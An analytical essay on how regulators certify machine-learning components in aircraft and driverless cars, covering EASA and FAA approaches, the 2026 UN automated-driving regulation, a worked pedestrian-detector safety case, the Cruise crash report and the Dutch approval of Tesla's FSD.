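A tracking filter combines the detections from successive images. The network's misses are not independent, because an aircraft that is invisible against a cloud in one image is probably still invisible a tenth of a second later. Suppose that the network misses an aircraft in 5% of images, and that the system fails only if the network misses it five times in a row. If the misses were independent, the system would fail about three times in ten million. But if one aircraft in 200 stayed hidden throughout the encounter, the system would miss at least one in 200, however many images the filter combined. The project therefore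 examined categories of error and measures of uncertainty as well as average accuracy.

A runtime monitor checks whether the incoming images resemble the data for which the manufacturer verified the network. Without it, the bound might not apply, and the crew would have no warning. The monitor can miss unfamiliar images, so the safety assessment also includes its error rate.

After identifying the hazards to which the network contributes, the project also considered how to divide assurance levels between the network and the conventional components. A conventional component can hardly serve as a runtime guard here, because a filter cannot recover an aircraft that the network failed to detect.

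Cima and colleagues state that their two projects have now investigated every step of the W-shaped process, but they include a disclaimer that the report creates no expectation of certification. That caution seems right. The project produced a coherent way to argue about such a system, but the calculations for single images suggest that the argument will support a function at level C or D long before it supports one at level A.

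### Explanations for engineers and explanations for crews

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. It distinguishes two audiences for this information.

Development and post-operations explainability is meant to help engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators connect inputs with outputs, find the model's limits, detect bias in the data and work out what went wrong. EASA therefore also wants the system to record data in service. For the traffic detector, an engineer might use a heatmap to see whether the network responds to the aircraft or to the horizon behind it.

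Operational explainability is for the people who use the output, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who receives a traffic warning has only a few seconds to respond, so a heatmap of network activity wouldn't help. The display might instead show where to look, how certain the detection is and whether glare has blinded the camera. A manufacturer can supply this information about the system's purpose and limits without knowing how the network works inside. EASA warns that crews can trust a system too much or too little, so the manufacturer has to test the display with people.

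The definition's requirement of "reliable" information is hard to meet for engineers and authorities. Given the watermark experiment, a heatmap centred on an aircraft would prove little. Removing the aircraft from the image and checking that the detection disappears would give better evidence.

EASA wants manufacturers to open the black box "as much as practicable", and a separate part of its framework covers the risk that remains where they cannot do so. Approval does not depend on a complete explanation. Of the kinds of understanding distinguished in the robot cell example, the agency insists that manufacturers understand the system's purpose, development process and limits. It treats an understanding of the mechanism as desirable and accepts safety measures in its place.

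### What pilots and companies object to

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, rejects that compromise. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the ECA considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The ECA also wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against giving AI even limited operational authority. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that a joint position paper by the ECA and the international pilots' federation takes the same position on human control.

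Halldale also reports EASA's case for the proposal. The agency points out that the proposal initially limits the criticality of systems, prohibits learning in service and adjusts its requirements to each system's authority. It adds that explanations should let operators understand the system's limits and intervene safely. This answers the pilots' concern about control better than their concern about opacity. Read literally, the pilots' condition would exclude any network whose processing nobody can follow, even one that only advises the crew.

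The pilots also demand that AI meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Applying the identical standard would be a weak check, because a neural network can pass DO-178C's coverage test with a single image. EASA instead seeks equivalent confidence from different evidence, and for now only in less critical functions. The pilots have a stronger point about Level 2, where the proposal does let a system act before a human decides. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035, which would leave time to settle the issue.

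Company representatives in the same article are more favourable. The regulatory team at CAE, which trains pilots, welcomes requirements that do not depend on a particular technology and expects authorities to demand proof of suitable training data. The ECA also wants those data protected, and says that companies should use data from pilots only with the pilots' collective consent, and not for punishment or commercial gain.

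### The joint standard and the American approach

EASA's specifications leave many methods to an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have been writing together. Like the concept paper, the standard uses a W-shaped process and adds a layer for learned components above DO-178C and its hardware counterpart. It covers only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

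The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rules. Until it is published, manufacturers have to settle more of the methods with EASA case by case.

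The FAA started from individual products. In its 2024 roadmap, it decided to work within existing certification processes, begin with less critical uses and approve only systems that stop learning before they enter service. Its test case was a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. An error has only minor consequences, so the function is at level D.

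Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing rules do not settle. Although the network was only part of the software, the FAA did not relax its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a valuable precedent, though one of them works for Collins. It is also an easy case, because the older algorithm can in principle supply the right answer for any test input, while nobody has such a reference for aircraft in camera images.

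The FAA objects mainly that the joint standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished product. The agency wants manufacturers to set requirements for the deployed model's accuracy, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the data cover the whole input range. It also wants them to describe the model's behaviour inside and outside the operating domain.

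The American emphasis on measurement helps an assessor who does not want to rely on the manufacturer's word, because an outsider with suitable data can measure a model's error again but can hardly repeat years of labelling and training. EASA faces a similar problem, and in its overview for other authorities it suggests that they ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Measurements alone are not enough, because the generalisation bound assumes representative, independent test data, and only records of data collection can support that assumption. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets should probably prepare both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that certifying twice would make some systems too expensive to build, and they want the two authorities to accept each other's findings.

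## Driverless cars: the 2026 United Nations regulation and its safety case

European aviation rules will at first keep neural networks out of the most critical functions. Car regulators can't do the same for a driverless car, because its trained components help decide when to brake. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for a regulation that makes type approval depend largely on a safety case. Earlier UN rules relied on a file of documents and a statement from the manufacturer.

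### The documentation package and the manufacturer's statement

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways. Under Annex 4, the manufacturer prepares three sets of documents. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A formal documentation package explains the system's functions, design and safety concept, and the authority uses it as the reference for its checks. The third set contains confidential analyses, such as fault trees, that show how component failures could combine into a hazard. These are "retained by the manufacturer, but made open for inspection", for example at its engineering offices.

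The manufacturer also states that the system is "free from unreasonable risks" for the people in the car and other road users. Regulation 79, the older rule on steering, has a narrower version, in which the manufacturer affirms that its strategy "will not, under non-fault conditions, prejudice" safe operation. Manufacturers could reasonably affirm this about conventional electronics, because designers could be fairly sure how they would behave as long as nothing broke. A pedestrian detector can miss someone while every part is working, so for a learned system the statement covers what is hardest to show. The statement establishes who is answerable if the claim is false, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

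Assessors spot-check the confidential analyses. Annex 4 requires the assessors to be competent in two road vehicle standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault. Regulation 171 on driver assistance (UNECE, 2024), which Tesla used in the Netherlands, has its own annex on audit and assessment.

Regulation 157 has some specific requirements, such as the following distance, and some general ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how the evidence for them differs. For a specific requirement, the manufacturer can file a table of every test and its result. The regulation sets no metric for the general requirements, so the manufacturer has to describe how the system responds in relevant situations and argue, with numbers where possible, that these responses are good enough. The new regulation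 depends much more on this second kind of evidence.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The forum voted on two texts with largely the same technical content. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide what to put into their own law. Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over.

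Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice dated 30 July gives the countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the process to take about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The table shows how this approach divides the work. It draws mostly on the January 2026 draft of the GTR, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American car industry association, reviewed section by section.

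| Element | What the manufacturer supplies | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Safety policy, risk management, control of suppliers, staff training, for the product's whole life | Audits the system |
| Test environments | Evidence that simulations are credible, down to the qualifications of the people who run them; track and road tests | Judges whether the results deserve trust |
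| Safety case | System description, safety concept, and claims with arguments and evidence; a review by someone independent | Reviews the case and may run confirmatory tests |
| In-service reporting | Reports on serious events and periodic reports on the fleet | Follows up, and can compare reports with recorded data |

Simulation needs its own assessment because most dangerous situations will be tested only there. A million simulated encounters with a child stepping out from behind a van prove little if the virtual camera produces cleaner images than the real one. The usual check is to repeat some of the runs on a track and compare the results. The Alliance objects to the rules on staff qualifications and reasonably argues that the accuracy of the simulation matters more than the operator's credentials.

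### The competent and careful driver

The general safety requirement is that the system drives "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Individual rules are stricter. In the January draft, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the system must obey traffic rules.

The Alliance complains that nobody can measure the general requirement, because the text defines neither the human baseline nor a way to show equivalence. It quotes the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". In November 2026 the working party sent the forum a guidance and interpretation document that is supposed to help. The document adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which describes the May draft. Under wording from July, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs'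 *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers are to explain how they determine and apply the concept of the human driver, and no approach is presumed better than another.

The manufacturer therefore proposes the human benchmark as well as measuring its system against it. Regulation 157 provides a model of the human driver for one situation, a car cutting in ahead, in which the driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising the risk. A manufacturer that assumed 1.5 seconds instead would have its modelled driver travel about ten metres further at 50 km/h before braking, and its own system would look better by the same amount. An assessor can catch this without understanding neural networks, but only by asking where the figure came from.

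### What assessors check and what they accept

Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 set out its requirements, and section 8 sets out how to assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from September 2026, some requirements have no corresponding assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Until this is fixed, assessors might not check a manufacturer's claim to meet a requirement that has no assessment provision.

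The guidance was also moving towards lighter checks of the management system. One proposal from July 2026 replaced a passage about "effective communication channels" with a sentence about the existence of such channels; the stated reason was to streamline the text. Another deleted the expectation that companies actively develop their staff's competence, and pointed assessors to the existence and upkeep of training plans. It is much easier to confirm that a plan exists than that it works, a weakness that worried the certification specialists in the interview study.

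The safety case gives an assessor more to examine. Inside Global Tech expects authorities to audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to see whether it covers the reasonably foreseeable ones. Canada submitted a paper on verifying the traceability of safety claims in November 2025, according to the list of drafting documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. An assessor traces a claim through the argument to a test record, then checks that the record concerns the software version in the application. MCAS would have failed that last check because the documents described an earlier version.

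Three things weaken the outside check, at least in the January draft of the GTR:

- Confirmatory tests are optional for each country.
- The draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer has to come from outside the company, or what qualifications the reviewer needs.
- The Alliance says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages.

The Alliance has an interest in that last claim because it opposes review before sale, but I would be surprised if the claim were far wrong.

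Regulation 185 also allows a car approved in one country to enter others whose officials may never have read the safety case. When Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competence applied to countries that merely receive an approval, the British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

### No special treatment for machine learning

The two regulations are technology-neutral, so a trained network and a hand-written program face the same requirements. The drafters therefore did not have to define AI, but the regulations give assessors little help with training data or retraining. An earlier proposal for a UN group on AI, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, stated that approval authorities and their test organisations "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems.

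Several countries now want to fill the gap, in different ways. In October 2026, Japan raised the issue of end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera picture to driving decision. Japan's paper lists their drawbacks as limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. Such systems may also have no separate pedestrian detector whose output an assessor can test. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements. The group responsible for the second phase of the work first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

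The Netherlands proposes an audited AI management system that covers data, model development, verification and changes. One stated advantage is that model updates would not need fresh approval. This is hard to reconcile with a UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, which treats a retrained system as a new version that needs new validation and assessment. Given the evidence about retraining, the UN paper's position seems safer to me, though an authority that had to reassess every monthly update in full would soon fall behind. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would add nine data set properties from an ISO document, including completeness, representativeness and independence, to the UN's AI guidance.

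### One branch of a safety case, for a pedestrian detector

The regulation does not specify how to argue that a trained component is safe, so manufacturers need a method from elsewhere. One of the best known is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces documents and part of the safety argument.

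Take a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in a city. The system must stop before it hits a pedestrian in its lane, and the first job is to turn this into a requirement for the detector. All figures in this example are invented. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops within

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 metres

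The manufacturer rounds this up generously and requires the detector to report pedestrians by the time they are 30 metres away. The branch of the safety case then looks like this.

| Stage | Claim | Argument | Evidence | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A report at 30 metres is early enough | The car stops within 23 metres | Hazard analysis, braking tests | System safety requirements; description of the operating domain |
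| Requirements | It is enough to report 99.9% of pedestrians by 30 metres in each of 12 listed conditions | A separate laser sensor covers the rest | Analysis of how both sensors fail | Safety requirements for the detector, with a validation report |
| Data | The data represent pedestrians in the operating domain | Every condition has enough examples, with correct labels | Counts for each condition; a second team's labels for 2,000 images | Data requirements; data log; data validation report |
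| Learning | The chosen model suits the task | It beat the alternatives on development data | Results for all candidate models | Model development log |
| Verification | The detector meets the requirement on new data | The test team kept its data from the developers | 3,000 encounters in each condition without a miss | Verification log and results |
| Deployment | It performs as well in the car | The car's computer gives the same outputs, and the car notices a dirty camera | Replayed recordings; track tests | Integration test report; log of erroneous behaviour |

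The 3,000 encounters are what the bound for failure-free operation requires for a miss rate of one in 1,000.

The 12 separate conditions matter because an average can hide a high miss rate in one of them. Suppose a tenth of all encounters happen at night, and the detector misses 1% of those and none by day. Its overall miss rate would be one in 1,000, low enough to pass a test of the average, even though its miss rate at night would be ten times the limit.

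An assessor can use simple arithmetic to find a serious fault in the first row that no knowledge of the network would reveal. On a wet road the car might brake at only 4 m/s², which makes the stopping distance 31 metres, so detection at 30 metres is too late. The manufacturer has to limit the speed in rain (40 km/h would reduce the distance to 21 metres) or require earlier detection.

Most of the other rows also allow some independent checking. The assessor can have a few hundred images relabelled, film pedestrians of its own choosing, and compare the dates in the logs to see whether developers had access to the test data. These checks can miss what was left out of the file. If the team recorded 3,001 encounters and discarded one miss as a labelling error, the results look perfect, so the assessor should ask for the discarded recordings too. Nobody can prove that the 12 conditions are the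 right ones, because the list depends on someone thinking of cases such as wheelchairs, costumes and people lying in the road.

Nothing in the table explains how the network recognises a person, and the argument would stay the same if the manufacturer swapped in a completely different network and repeated the work.

### The European Union's own regulation

The EU had its own rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the automated driving system of fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. As originally adopted, the regulation covered small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, in uses such as shuttles in a fixed area and automated valet parking. Like the UN texts, it requires an audited safety management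 system, an assessment of the safety concept, credible simulation, physical tests and in-service reports.

The UN regulation differs in giving a number for acceptable risk. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in 250 million miles, a considerably lower rate than the American average for human drivers. Demonstrating this rate through driving alone would take 750 million miles without a death, far more than a company with a few hundred shuttles could drive before approval. The figure is still useful because it makes the manufacturer state in the safety case how much risk remains, so an assessor can question the calculation.

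Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its type approval system soon after adoption.

### The United States: self-certification and voluntary guidance

American car makers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance. No such standard exists for automated driving. A company whose car meets the ordinary standards therefore doesn't have to show NHTSA a safety case before deploying it, although states such as California require permits.

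The United States nevertheless supported GTR 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected under the 1998 agreement to begin incorporating some or all of a new GTR into its own system, or to give written notice of why it can't. The AAMVA (2026), which represents state motor vehicle administrators, backed the draft's emphasis on performance. The Alliance also backed adoption, but argued that review before deployment amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to carry out. It would accept a rule requiring companies to document a safety case, with NHTSA checking documents and auditing afterwards.

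The Alliance also fears that plaintiffs' lawyers would obtain the safety cases. This is a real drawback, since engineers who expect their doubts to be quoted in court may stop writing them down. But the Boeing inquiries learned from similar internal papers that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and blanket protection from disclosure would make such findings harder.

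Federal proposals have so far been voluntary. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme called AV STEP, under which an independent assessor would have reviewed participants' safety cases and safety management. The Department of Transportation announced a new framework that April, partly to remove regulatory barriers, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) covers exemptions for commercial deployment. Most recently, NHTSA issued a notice on 31 July 2026 about updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, and the possible chapters include "Safety Case" and "Safety Management System". Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so a final version is a long way off, and companies would not have to follow it.

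In the meantime, NHTSA responds to incidents after they happen. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that on 8 July 2026 the agency wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", so it does not regard the incidents as rare exceptions. Reviewers of a safety case might have asked beforehand how the cars recognise flares and traffic cones. Without such a review, the agency depends on learning of incidents promptly and in full.

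### Cruise and the incomplete crash report

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes. Cruise's reports described the collision but left out the dragging, although employees knew of it by the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform officials in meetings. A poor internet connection had interfered, and nobody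 had then mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

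The UN texts would have helped in two ways. The January draft of the GTR requires a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise, which addresses the manoeuvre itself. The texts also require vehicles to carry a data storage system whose records are available for oversight, so an authority can compare a report with what the car did. The guidance is weaker on what counts as a failure. Under a July 2026 revision, a car fails to reach a safe state if it departs from the response that the manufacturer defined in its safety case, so a car that pulls over as planned has not failed in this sense, even when pulling over is wrong. The drafting group left for its next phase some cases in which the stopping place contributes to a collision. The San Francisco crash would have been reportable anyway because of the woman's injuries, but the first account would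 still have come from Cruise.

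## Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands: how far an authority relied on company data

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a driver assistance system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Its core is a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. RDW examined the system for about 18 months before Dutch customers could use it, using its own tests and data that Tesla had collected. Critics question how much RDW relied on the company, and outsiders can't easily check because RDW keeps most of the file confidential.

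### The exemption route

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed for long stretches while the driver stays in charge. Tesla's FSD does more than the regulation allows. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's framework law on vehicle approval, allows the approval of new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain why its technology is incompatible with a rule and describe the consequences for safety and the environment. It must also supply test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies with the rule.

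A national authority that accepts this evidence can issue a provisional approval for its own country. RDW points out that Ford had already used Article 39 to get approval for hands-off driving on motorways. Other member states may accept a provisional approval without repeating the assessment. Slovenia accepted Tesla's without testing the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states.

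Tesla's evidence file for the exemption, Tesla's *Article 39*, lists five requests.

| What Tesla asked for | Main evidence it offered |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvres on the system's own initiative, with hands off the wheel, on motorways | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manually driven Teslas |
| The same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions, across 214 million lane changes |
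| Manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive or has just received a warning | Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes followed a warning within seven seconds |
| Sharper cornering than the regulation allows | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manual driving |
| Driving faster than the detected speed limit to match traffic | 708 European samples; in 98% of high-speed cases, no faster than the median of nearby traffic |

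Much of this evidence comes from North America, although RDW says that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. The 2.5% in the third row is also less reassuring when expressed as nearly 13 million lane changes.

These five requests for exemptions concern what the car may do, not how it decides. A hand-written program that changed lanes without being asked or exceeded the speed limit would have needed the same exemptions. Tesla argues that a network whose path comes from continuous probabilistic optimisation is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations", but that explains little about these requests.

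### What the manufacturer has to file

The exemption replaces only the requirements that FSD cannot meet. For the rest, Regulation 171 requires a two-part file like the UN documentation package for motorway systems. According to the text published by UNECE, the part that goes to the authority includes:

- a list of every input and output, with its range and effect
- the limits within which each feature works
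- an outline of the software's architecture and the methods and tools used to design it
- the usual statement that the system is safe when nothing is broken, with an explanation and the relevant part of the validation plan

The authority must judge whether the explanation is "understandable" and "logical", and whether the manufacturer has completed a suitable validation plan. It audits the company's safety management and tests a selection of functions, normally following the manufacturer's own test procedures. It also simulates the failure of at least one component.

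Some of these checks suit a trained network better than others. The regulation words some requirements as "shall be designed to", including the one about responding to traffic lights and stop signs. It states that tests can't fully verify such requirements and requires the authority to assess the design, for example the control strategies. A network has no written rule for a red light that an assessor could read, so the assessor has to rely on tests even though the regulation states that they are insufficient for these requirements. RDW has not explained how it dealt with this.

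### RDW's account of its evidence

After a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It said its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs with their own equipment. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. It compared test vehicles running FSD with recent Tesla models without it, checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and had its own data experts review the company's statistical analysis.

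This is much more than the FAA did with MCAS, since RDW drove the product and examined how the manufacturer had gathered its figures. But a single car would have to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours. Unless about a dozen cars were on the road at once throughout, most of the distance came from outside RDW's own tests. It probably came from Tesla's engineering fleet, which by the company's count drove 793,000 miles (1.28 million kilometres) with FSD in eight European countries.

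RDW's own runs could show how the car handles a chosen roundabout or a pedestrian stepping out. But even if all 1,000 runs had gone perfectly, the 3/T bound would only support the claim that the car fails at most three times per thousand runs. Evidence about rarer failures had to come from the mileage, and therefore probably from Tesla.

RDW's statements about its use of Tesla's data are hard to reconcile. Sterling reports in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* that RDW said it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. In its own explanation, however, RDW refers to "the Tesla data used by the RDW" and says only that it does not rely solely on the manufacturer's information. Both statements can be true if the denial was about the safety statistics Tesla publishes and the explanation was about the European test data.

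It is also unclear what RDW's comparison established. In April RDW called FSD safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it called FSD "at least as safe". Under Regulation 171, however, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of manual driving in comparable situations, and Article 39 calls for equivalence with the requirements that the exemption removes. A system could be as safe as other assistance systems and still be more dangerous than an attentive person driving the same car without one.

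### The published statistics

The first public dispute was about figures Tesla uses in its marketing. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) revealed on 15 June that Tesla had sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024. After the Dutch approval, Tesla sent Swedish officials slides claiming that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. According to Electrek, ten of 11 independent researchers who reviewed Tesla's methodology called it misleading marketing.

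Tesla's safety claims have basic flaws. The company counted FSD crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with an American rate that included much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features. A claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives was based on the assumption that it would replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles.

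Vincent Karremans, the responsible minister, told parliament that the approval was not based on these statistics, and he refused to pause or reopen it (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

A review by Norway's road authority gives the minister some support. The authority examined data from the Dutch assessment and said they differed from the figures on Tesla's website. It has also told drivers that Tesla claims a larger safety advantage on its website than the data under review show. The June revelations are therefore better evidence about Tesla's lobbying than about RDW's decision. They do not show whether the European data had problems of their own.

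### Engineers compared with ordinary owners

That question came up in October in a Reuters investigation, also published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the evidence Tesla had sent to European authorities in April. Tesla's European study compared FSD cars driven by the company's professional engineering drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners.

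A trained driver who knows where the system struggles may take over early and avoid an emergency stop that an owner would have needed, so the comparison mixes the effects of FSD and the driver. The researchers also found the FSD mileage too small to compare crash rates. Tesla reports no collisions caused by FSD's performance in its 793,000 European miles, but zero collisions over that distance rules out only rates above about 3.8 per million miles, slightly below the 4.06 for human drivers in the independent Waymo study.

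Tesla instead used stand-in measures, including honking, indicator use, hard acceleration and braking, and automatic emergency braking. These events happen often enough to count over a short distance. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger. They considered hard braking a better sign, although nobody has firmly established how it relates to crashes. All seven said the study provides no evidence for the main claim in Tesla's campaign, that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

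Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. Its tests on fixed routes in six European cities partly address this. They covered more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crossings, with no safety-critical event and a pass rate above 99%. At roundabouts, 98.9% of 6,974 tests passed and about 77 failed. A company driver was in the car to catch mistakes, so these results also reflect expert supervision.

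RDW's comparison may share the main weakness. It also compared test vehicles with FSD to Teslas without it. Private owners in Europe could not use FSD before the approval, so professionals presumably drove the test vehicles. RDW's data experts may have corrected for this, but the authority has not said whether or how they did. This objection is the most directly relevant to the approval.

### The emails about cost and depth

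The investigation also drew on correspondence that Reuters obtained through public-records requests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises this correspondence. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether vehicle tests began that month.

In Europe the manufacturer pays for the assessment. In April 2025 Tesla objected to an invoice of €365,000 for five months' work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hourly account for every employee involved. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort". Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to observe some of them remotely. When Tesla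 resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not question the quality of Tesla's update process.

RDW says that contact with manufacturers is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. This is partly right, because an authority can't test a new system without the company's help, and any customer may query a bill. RDW had described the work as a "joint intensive testing programme" (RDW). But five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles who read the exchanges for Reuters were concerned about RDW's impartiality.

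Remote observation is a small concession if RDW chose the tests and received the raw recordings, but a large one if Tesla selected what to show. The reply about updates is more worrying, because an update may contain a retrained network. Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to comply with a separate UN regulation on software updates, so RDW may have examined the update process on another occasion. Even so, an audit of that process would not show how a particular new version drives.

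### What 24 million kilometres can show

In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Karremans told parliament the distance was 24 million miles, which would be 60% further. Tesla counted 23.6 million kilometres from 10 April to 5 June, with no collisions on highways and three on smaller roads. RDW could not immediately confirm Tesla's figures, and it has not defined "relevant".

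The American rates from Kalra and Paddock's calculation give a rough idea of what to expect from human drivers over the same distance, about 15 million miles.

| Event | Expected at American rates | What a count of zero would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.16 | Almost nothing: human drivers would have an 85% chance of the same result |
| Reported injuries | 11 | A rate probably below the American average |
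| Reported crashes | 28 | The same, with more certainty |

The fleet would have to drive about 443 million kilometres without a death, 18 times as far, to support a claim that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so the distance required there is longer.

The record is more informative about injuries and crashes. Even three crashes would be far fewer than 28, provided that Tesla counted every crash that would appear in the American statistics. Some of the difference will come from newer cars, safer roads and owners choosing when to use the system.

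The definition of an incident matters too. Under Regulation 171, a collision is safety-critical if someone needs medical assistance or if a restraint such as an airbag deploys. The manufacturer must report such a collision if the system was on at the time or within the preceding five seconds. If RDW used this definition, scraping a parked car would not count as an incident, nor would running a red light without hitting anyone.

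Most importantly, the record describes the system and its driver together. If FSD made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and drivers caught 999 out of 1,000, there would be a collision every 10 million kilometres, or 2.4 over the Dutch distance. A far better system that made a mistake every million kilometres, with drivers who caught only nine out of ten, would have the same record. If the first group of drivers relaxed and caught only 990 out of 1,000, their collisions would rise to 24. These figures are invented, but drivers relaxing in this way is a known risk of assistance systems, and the average car had covered only 600 kilometres, all in spring and early summer.

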